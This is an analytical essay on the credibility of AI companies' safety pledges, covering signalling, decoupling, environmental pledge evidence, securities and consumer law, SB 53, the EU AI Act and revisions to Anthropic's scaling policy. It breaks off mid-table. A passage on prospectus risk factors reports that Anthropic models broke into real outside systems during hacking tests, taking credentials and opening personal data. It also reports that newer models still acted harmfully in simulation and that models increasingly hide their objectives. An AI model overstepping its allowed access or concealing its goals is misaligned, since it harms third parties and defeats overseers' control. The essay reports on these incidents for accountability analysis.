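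A buyer should look for the least burdensome act that a careless company would still refuse, since any burden beyond that improves the sorting "not one bit", in Spence's words. The buyer also needs to ask which quality the act reveals. Education may be easier for people who are good at one job but not for people who are good at another, and an ISO certificate mainly reveals orderly management.

Spence's model also allows for requirements that everyone meets and that reveal nothing. If employers assume the worst about anyone without a degree, all workers may rationally get one, and employers will never learn that the requirement was unnecessary. Safety frameworks may have become this kind of requirement for some buyers.

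### How far one piece of evidence should move a reader

Real evidence is rarely as clean as in these models. Some careless companies accept outside testing by mistake, and some careful ones refuse it because they worry about trade secrets. Probabilities can account for these exceptions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 vendors have a substantive programme. A reader who knows nothing else about a vendor should then put the chance that it has one at 30%. Suppose also that 95% of vendors with a programme make a certain safety statement, compared with 80% of those without one. A certain costly act is less common, and 60% of vendors with a programme carry it out, compared with 10% of those without one.

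| Evidence | Vendors with a programme who provide it | Vendors without one who provide it | Chance of a programme if a vendor provides it | Chance if a vendor doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement | 285 of 300 | 560 of 700 | 34% | 10% |
| Costly act | 180 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 72% | 16% |

The 34% is 285 divided by the 845 vendors who make the statement, and the 72% is 180 divided by the 250 who carry out the act. The act is stronger evidence because it is six times as common among vendors with a programme as among those without one, while the statement is only about 1.2 times as common.

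The last column shows that when nearly every company makes a statement, the chance of a programme falls from 30% to about 10% if a company doesn't make it, while making it is little evidence of a programme. A buyer can therefore reasonably reject a supplier for having no safety framework without giving much credit to one that has it.

More documents don't help much either. Three independent statements of this kind from a vendor would raise the estimate only to about 42%. But the same few people often write a company's pledge, framework and questionnaire answers, so even 42% is too high.

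Nobody knows the percentages for AI companies, and readers who guess different ones will get different answers. But readers can often find out how common a statement is. Jones reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed a climate target in 2025, compared with 34% in the broader Russell 3000. Having a target therefore doesn't distinguish many large companies from one another, though it might be more informative about a small one.

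### What the models leave out

Spence deliberately set reputation aside because job seekers enter the market too rarely to build one for honest signalling. AI companies, however, sell to the same customers year after year. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), which is mainly about communication between AI agents, lists repeated interaction as a source of credibility and notes in its review of earlier research that a record of reliable behaviour can make statements credible even when they take no money or effort to make.

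Reputation deters lying only if people find out about the lies. Suppose a false claim wins a company $100 million, and exposure would cost it $400 million in later contracts. Lying is then profitable if the chance of exposure is below 25%. A false claim about uptime will almost certainly be exposed, but one about an internal test for bioweapons knowledge may not be.

Employees can raise the chance that a company is held to its safety statements. They see whether promised safety tests happen, and some of them took the job because of what the company said about safety. If it breaks its promises, they can complain, go to the press or leave, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Safety language is therefore riskier for a company that doesn't live up to it, particularly if it needs researchers who are hard to replace. But employees who own valuable shares also have a reason to keep quiet.

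A company can also adopt a policy in good faith and then carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, called this decoupling. An organisation adopts formal structures that outsiders expect, such as departments, policies and procedures, because they bring it legitimacy and resources. When these structures don't suit its daily work, it avoids conflict by letting the work diverge from them.

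Meyer and Rowan describe how organisations keep up the arrangement by leaving the details to professionals, making their goals vague, and avoiding measuring results. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," they write. An AI company could do the same by reporting how many safety evaluations it ran, but not what it changed because of them. Outsiders such as accrediting bodies and government agencies often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because inspection is troublesome and might destroy the confidence that everyone depends on. A bank's risk officer who checks only that a framework exists does the same.

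Decoupling needn't involve fraud. Meyer and Rowan thought that public displays of commitment could oblige staff to make things work behind the scenes, and might even be the best way to get them to try. They also expected organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper but differ in practice. Consistent with this, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that implementation scores for the same set of pledges ranged from 13.3% to 83.3%.

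### What happened after environmental pledges

Environmental pledges are older than AI pledges, and researchers can compare many of them with measured pollution. The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in October 1989, after the Bhopal disaster in India and a decade of falling public trust. Every member had to adopt the program's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and nobody outside had to check the results. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

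In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme made a difference, using the emissions reports that American plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type.

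Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, so membership was, if anything, a slightly bad sign. King and Lenox suggest that dirtier companies had more to gain from the cover membership gave them. Members also improved no faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in some models, but this result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

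Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, made outside certification mandatory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared participating plants with others in the industry, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on average. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on certificates for AI management systems, although a certificate with tougher requirements might do better.

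The evidence on net zero pledges, in which companies promise to eliminate or offset their greenhouse gas emissions by around 2050, is more hopeful. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) found in *Corporate net zero targets* that the number of large companies with such a pledge rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024, out of 1,972. Companies that already managed climate issues well were more likely to pledge. Before pledging, they averaged 1.84 on a score that gives more weight to difficult management practices, against 1.21 for the comparison group.

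To find out whether the pledge itself changed anything, Dietz and Hastreiter matched companies that had pledged with similar ones that hadn't yet, and compared how the two groups changed over the same years. The matched sample had 906 companies. Emissions seemed to fall slightly after a pledge, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Some of the more demanding management practices improved, often starting before the announcement. So a net zero pledge was some evidence that a company was better run, but poor evidence that its emissions were about to drop.

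Pledges with a deadline are simpler to check. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. They found that 88 companies missed their targets and that the targets of another 320 disappeared. Finnair, for example, had promised in 2017 to cut the carbon intensity of its business by about 17% from 2013 levels. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* reported that when 2020 came, Finnair's financial statements didn't mention the target, and the airline had set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

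The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant market reaction to a missed target. If customers learn about broken promises mainly from the press, the chance of exposure was about 3%, far too low to deter the liar in the invented example above. Jiang and colleagues also found that announcing a target had improved media sentiment and environmental ratings. Companies had therefore already benefited from the promise by the time they dropped it, and had little left to lose.

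The comparison only partly fits AI. There are few leading AI developers, journalists follow them closely, and customers can test some safety claims on the product. Many safety promises concern the next model rather than a date as distant as 2050. This should make it harder for a company to drop a promise unnoticed. King and Lenox mention one industry programme in American nuclear power that reportedly worked well. It too had few members, but a regulator could inspect their plants and order a shutdown, and they faced less competition than AI companies do.

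AI companies' safety claims are harder to check than polluters' environmental claims because AI safety has no measure equivalent to pounds of toxic emissions. King and Lenox could use ten years of legally required reports on specific chemicals, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. A company can miss a climate target only if somebody has defined the target and counted the emissions. An AI company that promises to keep risks "acceptable" may never produce a number that shows it broke that promise.

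## What the law makes of a safety statement

Courts, like researchers, can do little with a promise that nobody could prove was broken. But courts also consider where the company made the statement and who could rely on it, which can matter more than the wording.

The legal effect of a hypothetical statement such as "We test every new model for dangerous abilities before we release it" depends on where a company makes it. Signing it at a government summit gives nobody a right to sue. If it appears in an American prospectus and is false, people who bought the shares can claim their losses. On a product page, it can draw the attention of a consumer regulator. If it is in the safety framework that California requires large developers to publish, the state can seek a fine when the company skips the tests. A customer whose contract includes it can sue if the company breaks it.

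Prospectus law and consumer law punish false statements but don't require any testing, and a company that finds a safety statement too risky can delete it. Only the contract and the California statute require the company to do what the statement says.

### What share buyers can sue for

Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, included an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and they usually needn't have read the document. Directors, the executives who signed and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't use this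 defence.

Suppose an investor paid $83 a share, the price in Anthropic's offering, and the shares were worth $60 when the investor sued. The investor would claim $23 a share, minus any part of the fall that the company could prove had another cause, such as a bad month for technology stocks. Damages per share can't exceed the offering price, so in theory the most that all buyers together could recover is the amount the offering raised.

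The company could also argue that the false statement wasn't material. AI customers rarely name safety as their reason for choosing a supplier, so a defence lawyer could say that investors had no reason to care about it either. That argument would be awkward for Anthropic, because it warns in the filing that inadequate safety measures could lead to incidents, regulation and reputational harm that hurt its business (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

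Section 12 of the same act covers anyone who sells shares through a misleading prospectus or oral statement, such as one made at a presentation to investors. Buyers who still hold the shares can return them and get their money back with interest. Sellers can defend themselves by showing they didn't know of the error and couldn't have found it with reasonable care.

Both sections give investors some protection against insincere safety promises, but very little against a company that later drops its promises. Section 11 applies to the filing as it stood when it took effect, which Anthropic (2026) gives as November 18, 2026. If the company tested every model at that time and stops in 2027, the sentence was still true when investors relied on it. A promise about the future is misleading if the company never meant to keep it or had no basis for thinking it could. An honest change of mind later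 gives buyers no claim under Section 11.

In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that people who sue under Section 11 must trace their shares to the registration statement they complain about. This is hard for later buyers once insiders' other shares trade alongside those from the offering.

A first prospectus is the riskiest place for an American company to make a promise. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, meaning forecasts and plans. It protects a listed company from private lawsuits over such a statement if the company adds meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff can't prove that the company knew the statement was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings. The usual explanation is that a newly listed company has no trading history or past forecasts against which investors can judge its plans. Courts may still excuse a forecast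 that came with specific warnings, under an older doctrine called "bespeaks caution", but that protection is less certain.

That may be one reason Mowshowitz found so little in Anthropic's filing about sacrifices for safety. A sentence like "we will pause training if we can't make the next model safe" would be less risky for the company in a later annual report, so investors should compare that report with the filing.

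Hong Kong, where Zhipu and MiniMax listed, has similar rules with weaker private enforcement. Directors and others who authorised a prospectus must compensate people who subscribed for shares relying on an untrue statement in it, and a statement can count as untrue if its form and context make it misleading. Serious cases can lead to prison. But Hong Kong has no American-style class actions, so investors depend heavily on the regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission. In 2012 the commission got Hontex, a sportswear fabric maker that had issued a misleading prospectus, to offer investors about HK$1 billion for their shares.

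An investor would probably fail in a legal challenge to Zhipu's statement that it was the only Chinese signatory at the Seoul summit, because the investor would have to show that leaving out the later Chinese signatories made the statement misleading enough to affect the value of the shares.

### Praise, opinions and old news

Puffery is the legal term for praise too vague for a reasonable investor or buyer to rely on. The leading recent example is *Singh v. Cigna*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 2019. Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with the law and would keep devoting significant resources to them. In 2016 the agency that runs Medicare found serious compliance failures and barred Cigna from enrolling new customers in some plans. Shareholders sued, but the court ruled against them, calling the statements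 "banal and vague corporate missives" that investors could not reasonably rely on.

Most safety language in prospectuses and letters is at least as vague as Cigna's. Anthropic's founders put a letter to shareholders in the filing, which makes the letter subject to strict liability under Section 11. But Ortutay reports that the letter describes the company as "a deeply values-driven organization", which nobody could prove false.

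Specific details can expose a safety statement to a legal challenge because shareholders can check them. Massey Energy, an American coal company, told investors that safety came first and cited an accident rate that it said was lower than the industry's. In April 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. Shareholders alleged that the accident figures were wrong and the safety claims false. A federal judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million.

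In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court set out different rules for statements that begin with "we believe". Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes and told investors it believed that its contracts complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can still sue if the company didn't hold the opinion, or if the opinion was misleading because the company left out facts about its basis. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

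In its filing, Anthropic says "We believe that frontier AI companies must invest in safety and alignment" (alignment is the work of making models behave as their developers intend). The statement is a view about what companies ought to do, so it would be almost impossible to challenge. Saying "We believe our safeguards are adequate" would be much riskier for the company, because investors would assume it had tested them.

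Nolan reports that Anthropic also warns that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". If Anthropic later told investors that it believed a new model was well aligned but left out this doubt, the investors could argue under *Omnicare* that it had hidden how weak the basis for its opinion was.

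A warning can also mislead if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users over about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors in its risk factors that such flaws could occur. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that those risk factors had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in 2021 that investors could sue over those reports. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

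The Ninth Circuit ruled similarly in 2023 on Facebook, which had warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on it. The Sixth Circuit was less strict in a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, doubting that investors read risk factors as statements about the present. But Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco, within the Ninth Circuit, so its lawyers had good reason to take the Alphabet ruling seriously.

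### Anthropic's warnings and the incidents behind them

By Ortutay's page count, risk factors take up about 28% of Anthropic's filing and at most 15% of the filing from SpaceX, which owns xAI. The difference doesn't show which company is more worried about AI, because SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies initial public offerings, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a long and varied list of risks.

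Anthropic's warning about existential risk is less common. According to Nolan, the company warns of this risk particularly if people misuse advanced AI, turn it into a weapon or let it act with a high degree of autonomy, and acknowledges that the concern exists "within our organization". But Anthropic repeatedly ties its warnings to its own finances. For example, it tells investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could provoke a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business, even if its own models did no harm.

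Like any risk factor, the warning gives the company legal protection without committing it to do anything. If a disaster cuts the share price in 2027, Anthropic's lawyers can point to the page where the company described the risk. The warning would still be true if the company did nothing to prevent the disaster, since inaction would, if anything, make the disaster more likely.

The State of AI, a website about the industry, gives the risk factors more weight. It argues that Anthropic used to have unusually little to lose by talking about existential risk, because doing so set it apart from its rivals, whereas management is legally answerable for what it writes in a prospectus. This is partly right, since liability makes reassuring statements more credible and punishes companies for leaving dangers out. But it is hard to imagine a shareholder winning damages because a catastrophe the company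 warned of didn't happen. Anthropic still has about as little to lose from alarming statements as before, except that they might lower its share price, and investors bought its shares in record amounts anyway.

Warnings could cost the company more in personal injury lawsuits. People injured by an AI system may have to show that its developer could have foreseen the harm, and the developer will find that hard to deny if it has described the harm in public. Chakravorti reports that Anthropic tells investors its own statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Victims who win in court might therefore collect only part of their award.

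The most informative lines in the risk section describe past incidents. Mills reports that Anthropic discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, the model found a password, used it to get administrator access, gathered more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

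The company had already made some of this public in July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that three models had broken into three organisations' systems. Anthropic and the outside testing firm Irregular had asked the models to complete "capture the flag" exercises, a basic test of hacking skill. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, the test environment had internet access. Anthropic found the incidents when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

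If Anthropic had warned only that its models "could" enter other people's systems, it would have risked the kind of lawsuit that cost Alphabet $350 million. The law therefore partly required the disclosure, so it isn't proof of unusual candour. Readers can still trust it more than the warnings about humanity, because Section 11 punishes false accounts of past events. The same is true of the reassuring statement that Anthropic had found no evidence of a model trying to evade oversight. If the company had such evidence in its files, the statement would be false, and buyers of the shares could sue over it if it was material.

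In a follow-up assessment, Anthropic tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulation of one of the incidents. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than the earlier model, but still at what the company called "concerning rates". They took these actions only after writing that the environment was a simulation, which it was, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to the real world. An investor can use this assessment to check any later claim that the company has fixed the problem.

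Anthropic may owe more under its contracts than under securities law if another test goes wrong. Some of its agreements with outside evaluators expose it to unlimited liability for certain third-party claims, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

### The missing risks to everybody else

Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, wants Anthropic to produce a second prospectus, a "Public Risk Statement". It could draw on a register of 103 AI risks, compiled with Oxfam, that records who was harmed. According to Chakravorti, the first prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising.

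But a prospectus exists to inform investors, and some of Chakravorti's examples have little to do with this company's shares. In one, a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged a person in the Netherlands. If every prospectus had to cover the harms of a whole technology, investors would find it even harder to identify the risks specific to the company.

Chakravorti's point about Anthropic's legal form is stronger. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects, and Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort more than results. But the law requires the company to give this report to its shareholders, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the public purpose. Requiring a report for outsiders takes a different kind of law, which California and the European Union now partly provide.

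### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A large frontier developer is a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025 was far below the revenue threshold.

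The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several dangers, such as help with making weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The company must also describe its thresholds, its use of outside assessors and its protection of model weights. Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, but the state can now enforce these requirements.

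The act also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers are also banned from making such statements about whether they are following their framework. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The first ban isn't limited to official documents, so it could apply to a chief executive's essay or a founder's letter.

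Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, which run up to $1 million per violation. By Franzen's account, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $1 million every 16 minutes, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter a company of that size. But a listed company that tells investors it complies with SB 53 when it doesn't could also face a shareholder lawsuit, which can cost far more. The act also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations.

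Companies still set most of the rules they must follow. A developer can write a modest framework and follow it, or weaken an ambitious one if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. On its transparency page, last updated in July 2026, Anthropic says that its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, is its framework for complying with SB 53. It says that its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, "remains our voluntary safety policy". A reader who finds a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy should therefore check whether the compliance framework includes it too. If it doesn't, the duty to follow the framework probably doesn't cover the promise, though a false claim about keeping it might still break the first of the two bans.

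The two documents cover slightly different dangers. According to the transparency page, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The voluntary policy has thresholds for automated research in fields such as AI development, which the page doesn't list under the compliance framework. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as putting this kind of research, in which AI builds better AI, at the core of Anthropic's business plan. On that reading, the danger closest to the company's plans is named only in the voluntary policy, which California can't enforce.

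SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it defines them narrowly. Most categories involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. On the published facts, the break-ins during Anthropic's tests probably fall outside the definition. Investors learned of them through disclosure under securities law and the company's own announcement.

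New York's version, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less than California does. For violations, including false statements, the state's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Both laws face political opposition in Washington. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

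The European Union's AI Act goes further by imposing duties that don't depend on what a company has promised. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

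A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories to that chapter agree to write a safety framework and submit it to the European Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each covered model. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that it complies. Signing this code therefore means more than signing the Seoul commitments, because a regulator is responsible for enforcing the duties it describes.

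Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for misleading answers to its requests for information as well as for breaches of the main duties. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue from the first half of 2026 alone would be about $490 million.

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have fined a frontier developer under the California or EU law. The California law had applied for eleven months and the European Commission had been able to issue fines for four, and investigations often stay confidential until they end. A buyer can treat these duties as binding but can't yet tell how strictly regulators will enforce them.

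### Letters, interviews and product pages

A chief executive's essay can amount to securities fraud even if it never appears in a prospectus. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 covers false statements in connection with the purchase or sale of shares, wherever a company makes them. It also applies to private companies such as OpenAI. Suing under it is harder than suing under Section 11, because investors must prove that the speaker lied or was reckless, that they relied on the statement and that it caused their loss.

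The SEC doesn't have to prove that investors relied on a misleading statement or lost money because of it. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. After the first of two fatal crashes, Boeing had assured the public that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown. According to the SEC, the company already knew that a flight-control system posed a safety problem. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the findings. An AI company that publicly calls a model safe while its own tests show a serious danger would run a similar risk.

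The SEC's AI cases have mostly concerned false claims about how companies used AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways that they didn't. In April 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, who had raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the SEC, contract workers completed them by hand. These claims were easy to check because they were about whether software did a specific task. A claim that a company manages severe risks responsibly would be far harder to disprove.

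The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has a broader rule. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. Companies must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so "we test every new model" would be deceptive on a product page if nobody had run the tests.

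The agency has already applied this rule to a safety product that used AI. In November 2024 Evolv, which sells AI-powered weapons scanners to schools, settled charges that it had exaggerated the scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. The company paid nothing, but it had to let some schools cancel their contracts, which may be worth more to a customer than a fine.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It gets an order against the company instead, and violating that order can be very expensive. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion for violating an earlier FTC privacy order and $100 million to the SEC over misleading risk factors.

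In October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic a demand for information about consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security, as Franzen found in the filing. Such a demand lets the agency compare what Anthropic tells customers with the company's internal records, something investors and buyers can't do. It doesn't mean that Anthropic has done anything wrong.

| Type of statement | Who can enforce it | Remedy |
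| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pledge, such as the Seoul commitments | Nobody directly | None for breaking the pledge itself |
| Factual claim in a US prospectus | Buyers of the shares; the SEC | Compensation or the purchase price back; SEC penalties |
| Risk factor in a US prospectus | The same, if it misleads about the past or leaves out a material risk | The same; no duty to prevent the harm |
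| Claim in a Hong Kong prospectus | People who subscribed for shares; regulators and prosecutors | Compensation, a court-ordered buyback, fines or prison |
| Public letter or interview | Investors who can prove fraud; the SEC | Damages; SEC penalties |
| Advertisement or product page | The FTC; state attorneys general | An order to stop, sometimes cancelled contracts or refunds; fines for breaking an order |
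| Framework under SB 53, or a false statement about it | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Framework under the RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York's attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Safety duties under the EU AI Act | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Promise in a supply contract | The customer | Damages, or whatever else the contract provides |

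## How to read the wording of a pledge

A customer with a contract or a regulator that can issue fines can hold a company only to what it promised, and safety pledges often promise less than a quick reader thinks. One way to check a pledge is to work out the least a company could do and still truthfully say it had kept it. If the company could carry on as before, the pledge has no content.

Seven questions help to work out what the lazy company could get away with:

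1. Who acts? "We will" makes one company responsible, while "the industry must" makes nobody responsible.
2. What will they do? The action should leave something an outsider can look for, such as a report or a postponed launch. "Prioritising safety" leaves nothing.
3. What triggers it? Some pledges apply all the time, but the most serious ones usually wait for an event, such as a model reaching a certain level of ability.
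4. By when? Without a date, a company that has done nothing can say it hasn't finished.
5. Who decides that the trigger has been met? It is usually the company, which may have a commercial reason to decide that it hasn't.
6. What follows a breach? If the text is silent, the answer depends on the law and on whether anybody notices.
7. How can the text change? A promise that the company can rewrite overnight lasts only as long as the company wants it to.

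### Verbs, qualifiers and conditions

The main verb matters most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's current frontier safety framework, contains verbs of very different strengths:

| Wording | What Anthropic must do | What would break it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We will publish" a risk report every three to six months | Publish | Six months without a report |
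| "We will strive to avoid" lowering goals just because it can't reach them | Try | Proof that it didn't try |
| "We expect to continuously meet" the recommended standard on basic chemical and biological weapons | Nothing, since this is a forecast | Nothing, if the forecast was honest |
| "We may provide public notice" of a serious violation | Nothing | Nothing |
| "A frontier developer should make a strong argument" that its models are safe | Nothing, since this is advice to the industry | Nothing |

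A pledge can also pair a strong verb, such as "will", with a weak action. Anthropic says it "will work toward a practice of" seeking public outside review of its risk reports, so it keeps this pledge as long as it is working toward that practice, even if it never establishes it.

Qualifiers such as "where appropriate" and "as needed" nearly always leave a decision to the company. They weaken a pledge less when the text defines them and gives someone else a say. For example, Anthropic must get an outside review whenever a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". The policy defines "significantly redacted" as leaving out so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agreed with the company. The chief executive can decide that a report fits this definition, but so can the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested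 trustees can elect a majority of Anthropic's board.

A pledge that depends on what rivals do depends on facts that the company and the reader may not know. "We will delay release until our safeguards are adequate" is a promise about one company, but adding "if our competitors do the same" means a single careless or secretive competitor can cancel it. Anthropic made a change of this kind in 2026.

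### The promise to pause

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for labs that handle dangerous organisms. Each level paired a set of dangerous abilities with the safeguards the company needed before it could go on. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it had a 50% success rate on listed tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

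Anthropic pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. It separately promised to pause training before a model's abilities outstripped the measures for containing it. Without that second promise, the "and/or" could have let the company delay a release but continue training. In a footnote, the company added that catastrophic risk from other companies' language models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose such a risk.

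In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to a British government proposal, Anthropic called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy and said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

The 2023 text is fairly strong on who acts, what they do and what triggers the action. It is weaker on who decides, because Anthropic judged its own models, and on how the text can change, because Anthropic could revise it. It also left level 4 blank, though Anthropic promised to define that level's tests before it trained a level 3 model.

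Over the next two years Anthropic kept its main promise but loosened some of the details. In October 2024 it made the threshold for self-copying a "checkpoint", so reaching it would lead to more testing but no longer automatically to stricter safeguards. It also doubled the interval between full rounds of testing to six months. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define each level's tests in advance. In May 2025 it decided that level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, and it put level 3 safeguards into effect the same month.

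Anthropic explained each change in its log. On insiders, it argued that few employees would be capable of the theft, and that the main weapons danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. That may well be right, but a change made just as a requirement falls due deserves a closer look than one made years ahead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks below acceptable levels. Further down, it said that if the company couldn't put level 3 safeguards in place immediately, it would instead act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime. A forum post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit*, reasonably criticized Anthropic's presentation as misleading, because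 the policy never strictly required a pause.

### The 2026 rewrite

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. But it said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like", and it replaced the policy two weeks later.

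Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required, at a minimum, security good enough to stop state-level thieves for any model that could dramatically speed up AI development. Version 3.0 makes that level of protection a recommendation. Anthropic now promises to research it instead, by completing "moonshot" projects that explore how to achieve unprecedented security.

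| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause scaling and/or delay deployment | Delay in certain situations that depend on rivals | The same, but Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in others |
| If rivals' models are dangerous | No excuse | Can remove the duty to delay | Can remove the duty to delay |
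| Highest threshold | Level 4 and above, not yet defined | A model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or a doubled pace of progress |

The promises that depend on rivals are in an appendix, which describes three situations:

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
| --- | --- | --- |
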